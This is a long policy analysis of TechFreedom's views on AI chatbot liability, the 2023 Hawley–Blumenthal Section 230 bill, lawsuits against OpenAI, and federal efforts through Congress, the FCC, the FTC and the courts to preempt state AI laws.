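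Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* asked why the senators needed a bill if, as Cox and Wyden believed, Section 230 did not cover AI. A privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) sensibly answered that courts have tended to read Section 230 as broadly as they can, and that Hawley wanted to stop them before they applied it to AI.

TechFreedom's coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders on 11 December 2023. The copy posted by R Street Institute (2023) has ten organisations on it. A later one from CCIA (2023), a trade association that joined the next day, has fourteen:

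- civil liberties and free speech groups: the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression;
- free-market groups: Americans for Prosperity, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance;
- industry groups: CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association; and
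- TechFreedom itself, the Copia Institute and the Association of Research Libraries.

Joshua Levine of the American Action Forum signed as an individual. Ari Cohn of TechFreedom was the contact for all of them.

The signatories mainly objected to the breadth of the definition, which would cover predictive text, perhaps even grammar checkers, and many of the tools that recommend or moderate posts. The bill also applied whether or not the AI contributed to what made the content unlawful. In the signatories' example, a platform could be sued over libellous lyrics that a musician wrote alone and recorded with the platform's AI production tool.

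To see how far this might go, suppose a cycling forum runs every post through a generative AI filter, which removes abusive posts and writes a short reason for each removal. The filter removes a post by Ann, who sues because she thinks the forum is biased against her opinions. It lets through a post in which Bob falsely accuses a mechanic of theft, and the mechanic sues too.

Under current law, the forum could probably get both suits dismissed early, since Ann and Bob wrote the posts. The mechanic could still sue Bob. Using an AI filter would not change the forum's protection, at least if other courts follow *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024). Crowell & Moring report that a federal court found in that case that a website did not lose its immunity by moderating with generative AI.

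S. 1993 would have changed both cases. Ann's claim is about a removal that the AI made, so the forum would lose the main shield. It could still rely on a separate clause that protects services when they voluntarily remove objectionable material in good faith, which the bill left unchanged. The forum would probably win, because the First Amendment generally lets a private forum choose its posts, but good faith depends on the facts, so it would probably have to hand over documents and pay lawyers for months first. The mechanic's suit is more dangerous, because the good-faith clause doesn't cover posts left up. He would argue that publishing Bob's accusation involved generative AI, because the filter had read it and passed it. If the judge agreed, the forum would have to defend itself against a libel claim over a post it did not write. It could recover its shield by going back to a list of banned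 words, so the bill would encourage forums to stop using AI to filter harmful content.

A judge might disagree, because a libel claim would rest on the publication of Bob's words, and the filter did not make them false. The coalition treated the broadest reading as nearly certain when it warned of liability for "virtually all content". Still, services would have had to fight lawsuits to learn how broadly courts would read "involves". The drafters could have avoided most of this by removing immunity only where the AI wrote the unlawful part.

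The signatories also objected that the bill would allow claims under state law, which Section 230 largely blocks. They pointed to a 2023 Texas bill that would have created civil liability for services that let residents read material helping them obtain abortion pills. Section 230 would have blocked enforcement, but under S. 1993 a state could have enforced such a law against any site that offered users generative AI tools. This was a strong argument for such a coalition because it gave liberals a concrete reason to distrust a bill that a Democrat had co-sponsored.

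On 13 December, two days after the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), published by Hawley's office. The bill never left committee and expired when that Congress ended.

### What TechFreedom claims about chatbots

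TechFreedom does not appear to have claimed that Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. The coalition letter cites Miers and the lawmakers who wrote the statute on opposite sides of the question, notes that the courts had not ruled, and objects that the bill would cut the debate short. In TechFreedom's press release, Cohn criticizes the bill for drawing a line "with a backhoe rather than a scalpel", but takes no position on what the statute now covers. Barthold defends chatbot output under the First Amendment instead.

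The claim would fit badly with Barthold's argument anyway. The more a chatbot's output expresses the developer's own choices, as he argues it does, the more the developer looks like a creator of the content, which is roughly why Miers abandoned her earlier position. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned similarly in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that TikTok's personalised recommendations were the company's own expressive activity and so fell outside Section 230. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, even though the readers wrote them. But a chatbot's answer usually has no other author. Barthold's argument from the rights of readers avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on who the speaker is.

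AI companies face the same tension in court. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes OpenAI's answer to a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself. OpenAI argued that the parents' claims would restrain protected speech. In the same document, it argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and that the boy had got round its guardrails. Defendants may make alternative arguments even if they conflict, so this is ordinary legal practice. But if legislators followed these arguments, almost nobody would be responsible for what a chatbot says.

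### Toolmakers and the people who use their tools

Cohn argues that toolmakers should not be liable because generative AI is "a tool like any other" and no safeguard can stop every determined abuser. If the maker is liable, lawyers will pursue the company because it has money, and the person who meant to do harm may escape. The letter also describes an odd consequence of S. 1993, which withdrew Section 230's protection from providers but not from users. If Section 230 does cover chatbot output, someone who tricked ChatGPT into writing a libel could repost it with immunity while OpenAI faced the lawsuit.

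The White House has since moved close to Cohn's position. In its 2026 framework for AI legislation, it asks that states not hold developers liable when someone else breaks the law with their models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*.

One argument for holding AI companies liable is that the risk of liability encourages them to invest in safety. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024), which examines defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death, argues against categorical immunity partly for this reason. A developer can test a model, change its training and watch for abuse, none of which a victim can do. The paper also finds many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model generates, so removing an immunity would not by itself lead to many successful claims.

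Carson's point about authorship weakens the comparison with other tools, since a language model may write the threats in a blackmail letter, whereas a word processor only records them. It doesn't follow that the maker should pay every time. Cohn observes that safeguards always fail somewhere, which is a good argument against strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it has been. It is a poor argument against negligence, under which a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Miers takes a similar view, finding it hard to justify liability where a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvented them.

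The larger gap in the toolmaker argument is that many of the recent cases have no malicious user to sue. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is both the user and the person harmed. Someone who asks an innocent question about a neighbour and is falsely told that the neighbour has a criminal record hasn't misused anything.

Discussing the suicide cases, Barthold rejects the idea that a chatbot is a defective product when its words cause harm, since books and films are products too and can carry dangerous messages. "When a book binding explodes, call me," he writes. He notes that American law does not normally hold one person liable for another's suicide without a special relationship between them, such as custody. He leaves room for a narrow set of claims that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, but would require strong proof.

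His comparison with books has some precedent. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) describes two foragers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms it described as safe. They sued the publisher and lost. But the publisher had not written the book, and a chatbot's maker can't point to a separate author in the same way.

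### Lawsuits and bills in 2025 and 2026

The *Garcia* settlement left these arguments undecided, and new suits have raised them again. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state accused OpenAI and its chief executive of releasing ChatGPT while knowing it was harmful, and sued for product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of state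 attorneys general was investigating the company. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously.

Legislatures are also moving toward holding AI companies liable. *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reported in April that 25 states were considering liability for companies that fail to protect chatbot users, and that three had already enacted protections. A New Jersey bill would impose strict liability, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a statutory duty of care. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that has helped fund TechFreedom, opposed a Minnesota bill with strict liability provisions, arguing that vague standards would make companies censor too much or withdraw useful tools. Barthold had moved to NetChoice by September, when the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026)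 listed him as a litigation fellow there on a panel about AI and speech.

TechFreedom does not appear to have filed a brief in Florida's suit or commented on it. Its principles weigh against some of the claims and in favor of others. Barthold's paper gives it reasons to resist the negligence and product liability claims, which would make OpenAI pay for what ChatGPT wrote. The deception claims concern what OpenAI itself told the public about its product. Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment offers much protection for misleading customers about safety, and TechFreedom has been asking governments to enforce this kind of consumer protection law.

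## Who does TechFreedom think may override state AI laws, and who are its allies?

TechFreedom wants the federal government to override, or "preempt", burdensome state AI laws, and it thinks only Congress can do so broadly. Under the Constitution, federal law displaces conflicting state law, and Congress may also reserve a whole subject for itself. President Trump has the same goal, but his administration first pursued it through federal agencies and lawsuits. TechFreedom has argued since October 2025 that the agencies lack this power, and groups that want to keep the state laws agree.

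### One consumer protection law for AI

*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Sayyed and Jung, 2025), submitted to the Department of Justice in September 2025, proposed that Congress stop states from applying their own consumer protection laws to AI. State attorneys general would instead enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act in federal court. Under this plan, Florida would have had to show the FTC its complaint and evidence 30 days before bringing its deception claim against OpenAI, and the FTC could then have taken over the case. Florida could have sought an order to stop the deception, and perhaps refunds, but not civil penalties for a novel practice. Private citizens could not have sued. The plan is modeled on a privacy bill that the Obama administration drafted in 2015.

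Szóka, Sayyed and Jung start their proposal from the position that Section 230 does not protect generative AI services, which TechFreedom avoided saying in its 2023 coalition letter. The statute protected most older digital services, so courts seldom had to decide how state consumer law applied to them. If AI companies lack that protection, differences among state laws matter more to them.

By TechFreedom's count, thirty states and the District of Columbia tell their courts to interpret consumer protection law consistently with federal law. Of the other twenty states, five treat federal decisions as persuasive. Legal doctrine therefore varies less than the usual talk of fifty regimes suggests. The states differ from federal law much more over who may sue and for how much. Every state allows private lawsuits, which the FTC Act does not, and most allow statutory, triple or punitive damages.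 Most also let plaintiffs win without showing that they relied on the deceptive statement. Making the law uniform on TechFreedom's terms would therefore weaken consumer protection in most states.

The plan is also in tension with the existing-law approach, which relies partly on state consumer protection law. The plan would require judges to give "substantial weight" to the FTC's interpretations, and the following July the FTC proposed one that TechFreedom considers unconstitutional.

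### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Senator Ted Cruz had already tried to add a blunter measure to a budget bill that summer, a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

In December, Trump signed an executive order intended to curb state AI laws without Congress. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws, and the states that had them would lose access to some federal broadband money. The FCC was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC was to explain when its statute overrides state law. Jung (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, noted that only the Justice Department met the 11 March deadline.

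On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to preempt unduly burdensome state laws. Jung welcomed the shift to Congress, "where it should be". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how companies sell and people use AI. The draft was much narrower than the moratorium. It was also narrower than TechFreedom's own plan, because states could still have applied their ordinary consumer protection laws to AI products.

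The sponsors' bill, now the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover much the same subjects. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the bill's sponsors are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules. That would give TechFreedom little of what it wants, since a company operating nationally would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

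### The FCC and the Communications Act

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the FCC to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. In the half of their October filing on the FCC, Dunstan and colleagues agree that preempting state AI laws is necessary but argue that the FCC cannot do it.

Dunstan and colleagues start with a rule from a 1986 Supreme Court decision that an agency can override state law only while acting within the powers Congress gave it. Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio. A 2020 federal statute defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition doesn't require a network, and an AI system can run entirely inside one data centre. They argue that sending a model's answers over the internet doesn't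 give the FCC authority over the model, just as carrying produce on highways doesn't give the Department of Transportation authority over farming.

The FCC also claims ancillary authority, meaning power over matters its statute does not name. Courts accept such a claim only when the FCC can tie it to a power the statute grants. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out FCC rules meant to protect broadcasters' copyrights because they appeared to be "ancillary to nothing". In 2010 the same court ruled that a general statement of congressional policy was not enough to support a claim of ancillary authority.

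The FCC has long treated companies that merely send content over the internet as outside its reach, even in the years when it regulated broadband providers most heavily. It has never regulated Netflix, which by one estimate accounts for as much as 15% of the world's internet traffic. This history would weaken any argument the FCC might make that it can regulate AI because AI puts heavy traffic on networks the agency regulates.

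That leaves Section 253 of the Communications Act, which FCC chairman Brendan Carr has suggested as a basis. It forbids state and local rules that prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service. Dunstan and colleagues reply that a challenger must show a direct effect on the service, and that courts have long let states police phone companies' advertising, billing and fraud. Their main objection is that AI isn't telecommunications, which the Act defines as transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". They emphasise that AI need not transmit anything. This is true but helps them little, since most people reach chatbots over the internet. The rest of the definition helps them more, because a chatbot is useful only if it returns something other than the user's own words.

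The argument is convincing, and it leaves the FCC only a narrow role in protecting networks from AI that might damage them. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, also sees "a major obstacle" to preempting state AI laws under the Communications Act. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, reaches the same conclusion from a 2025 appeals court ruling that broadband itself is not a telecommunications service. TechFreedom's argument is stronger because it would hold even if courts later ruled otherwise on broadband. In June 2026, the FCC was still waiting for the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws.

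### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

Trump directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The idea is that a state law against algorithmic discrimination may force a model to give inaccurate answers, and that a company supplying those answers misleads its customers.

Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, considers three ways federal law can override state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, but the FTC Act contains no such language. Congress can also reserve an entire field for federal law, as it has with nuclear safety. It plainly hasn't done so with consumer protection, because every state has its own law and the FTC often works with the states to enforce them. That leaves conflict preemption, which applies when nobody can obey both the state and federal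 laws. A state law that required companies to deceive people would qualify. But courts presume that Congress did not mean to override state law unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose", and Section 5 of the FTC Act is written in very general terms.

Jung concluded that the FTC would have to make a formal rule, which would require two rounds of notice, economic analyses, probably hearings, and proof that the deception is widespread. He expected this to take years. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, estimates about seven years and agrees that a policy statement could not create new preemption. Jung also disputed the premise, writing that no state law then in effect required ideological bias and that Colorado's could be defended as an attempt to stop models from copying bias in old hiring and lending decisions.

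In June, Jung applied a looser standard to Congress. A Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal centre help agencies develop voluntary best practices for AI. Jung argued that this would let agencies occupy the whole field and so preempt state laws by implication. But voluntary best practices are poor evidence that Congress has a clear and manifest purpose to preempt state laws.

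On 10 March 2026, the day before the FTC's deadline, TechFreedom asked the agency to take public comments first. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), an open letter to the two remaining commissioners, bases several arguments on Republican sources. Trump's 2019 order told agencies to treat guidance as non-binding and to seek public input when appropriate. His first Justice Department promised not to use guidance to coerce the states. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, objected in 2024 to "de facto rules" that an agency announces through a supposedly non-binding statement. The letter adds that a 1999 order requires agencies to consult state officials before they preempt state law by regulation.

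On 1 July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that treats an AI company as potentially deceptive if it steers outputs toward undisclosed ideological goals. The FTC's announcement (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a company could not defend itself by saying it had altered the outputs to comply with state law. A company might therefore face conflicting demands from the FTC and a state until a court ruled.

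In TechFreedom's response, filed on 31 July, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), *Comments of TechFreedom*, challenge the deception theory on First Amendment grounds and do not argue about preemption. They write that the FTC polices commercial speech, and that most of what a chatbot produces is not commercial. In 2004 the agency declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because it could not have done so without judging the news. It also never tested encyclopedias' promises of impartiality. To decide whether a chatbot's answers are as objective as its maker promised, the FTC would have to decide which answers are right. TechFreedom accepts that the FTC could act against hidden advertising in a chatbot's answers, or against easily disproved health claims. The FTC offers companies a disclosure as a way to avoid a deception claim, but TechFreedom describes that disclosure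 as compelled speech.

If they are right, the preemption claim also fails, because an unconstitutional federal ban cannot preempt a state law.

Bilal Sayyed, TechFreedom's senior competition counsel and a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, addressed preemption in a comment he filed in a personal capacity. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that companies can obey both state AI laws and the federal ban on deception. Suppose a state required a seller of hiring software to adjust its rankings so that they did not disadvantage older applicants. If the seller made the change and told employers about it, it would follow state law without deceiving anyone, because deception is a mismatch between what a company represents and what its product does. The FTC accepts in its own draft that adequate disclosure changes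 what consumers expect.

This is the best answer to the FTC's theory, and it doesn't depend on how courts classify AI speech. Sayyed reconciles it with his colleagues' objection to compelled disclosure by arguing that a company may describe its design in its own words, and that a constitutional problem arises only if the FTC dictates the description. If a state law unconstitutionally forces a company to change its outputs, he thinks the company should challenge it under the First Amendment. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November.

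### xAI's suit against Colorado

The administration can also act without Congress through lawsuits. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the law, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Within days, a court blocked enforcement.

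Jung described this as the task force's first win but argued in his June commentary that litigation "is not enough". Each suit addresses only one law, the challenger has to prove that law invalid, and the case may take years. In Colorado the department could rely on a private company to sue first, but cases it brings alone are harder. He concluded that Congress was gridlocked and that a patchwork of state rules "seems inevitable".

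The outcome in Colorado supports Jung's argument more than it supports his description of it as a win. No court ruled on whether the law was valid, so the suit set no precedent that would bind another state. The suit may have helped push Colorado toward a weaker law, which relies mainly on notice to consumers and drops many of the old law's testing requirements. Jung wrote on 22 June that Governor Jared Polis was expected to sign this replacement, but Broadband Breakfast reports that Polis had signed it on 14 May.

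### Laboratories or a patchwork

Supporters of state laws argue that the states are doing what Congress has failed to do. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. At a debate in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), he proposed that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He opposed even a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

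The number of state AI bills is a poor measure of what companies must comply with. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), counts more than 1,200 in 2025 and around 1,400 so far in 2026, but finds that more than 80% did not advance and that most cover only limited uses in particular sectors. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that legislators have retreated from broad laws, some of which governors vetoed, to more targeted ones.

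TechFreedom replies that companies offering one service nationwide need one set of rules, and that the threat of a lawsuit can make them settle or change a product even when the claim is weak. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, said at the December debate that online safety laws can conflict, because some require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He warned that small firms might leave some states.

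Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. His proposal does not fully answer Schruers, because conflict preemption doesn't help when two states' laws contradict each other. But such contradictions call for a federal rule on the disputed point and don't justify suspending state laws on subjects where Congress has no rule of its own.

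### Allies on preemption and on agency power

TechFreedom's allies on preemption are mostly free-market groups and technology companies. It presents a series of webinars on technology cases with the Washington Legal Foundation. For the May 2026 webinar on preemption, TechFreedom listed Jung alongside speakers from the libertarian Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. Dunstan and colleagues support their call for preemption with articles from R Street and the Washington Legal Foundation, which recommended the moratorium as a "strategic pause". CCIA and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, both want a single national standard. The AI company Anthropic, however, has asked Congress to interpret any preemption narrowly and to resolve doubts in favour of the states.

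A different set of groups agrees with TechFreedom about federal agencies' power to preempt state laws. EPIC told the FTC that it has no authority to do so, and Democratic state attorneys general have also opposed preemption by federal agencies. Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a joint comment on the FTC's statement with Fight for the Future, another digital rights group. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth", which is close to TechFreedom's objection. Not all the critics come from the left. The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, also wants the FTC to revise its discussion of preemption.

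These groups agree only on who has the power to override state AI laws. EPIC wants to keep strong state laws, while TechFreedom has urged Congress to preempt burdensome ones "as quickly as possible". A clear statute from Congress would remove TechFreedom's objection to preemption but not EPIC's.
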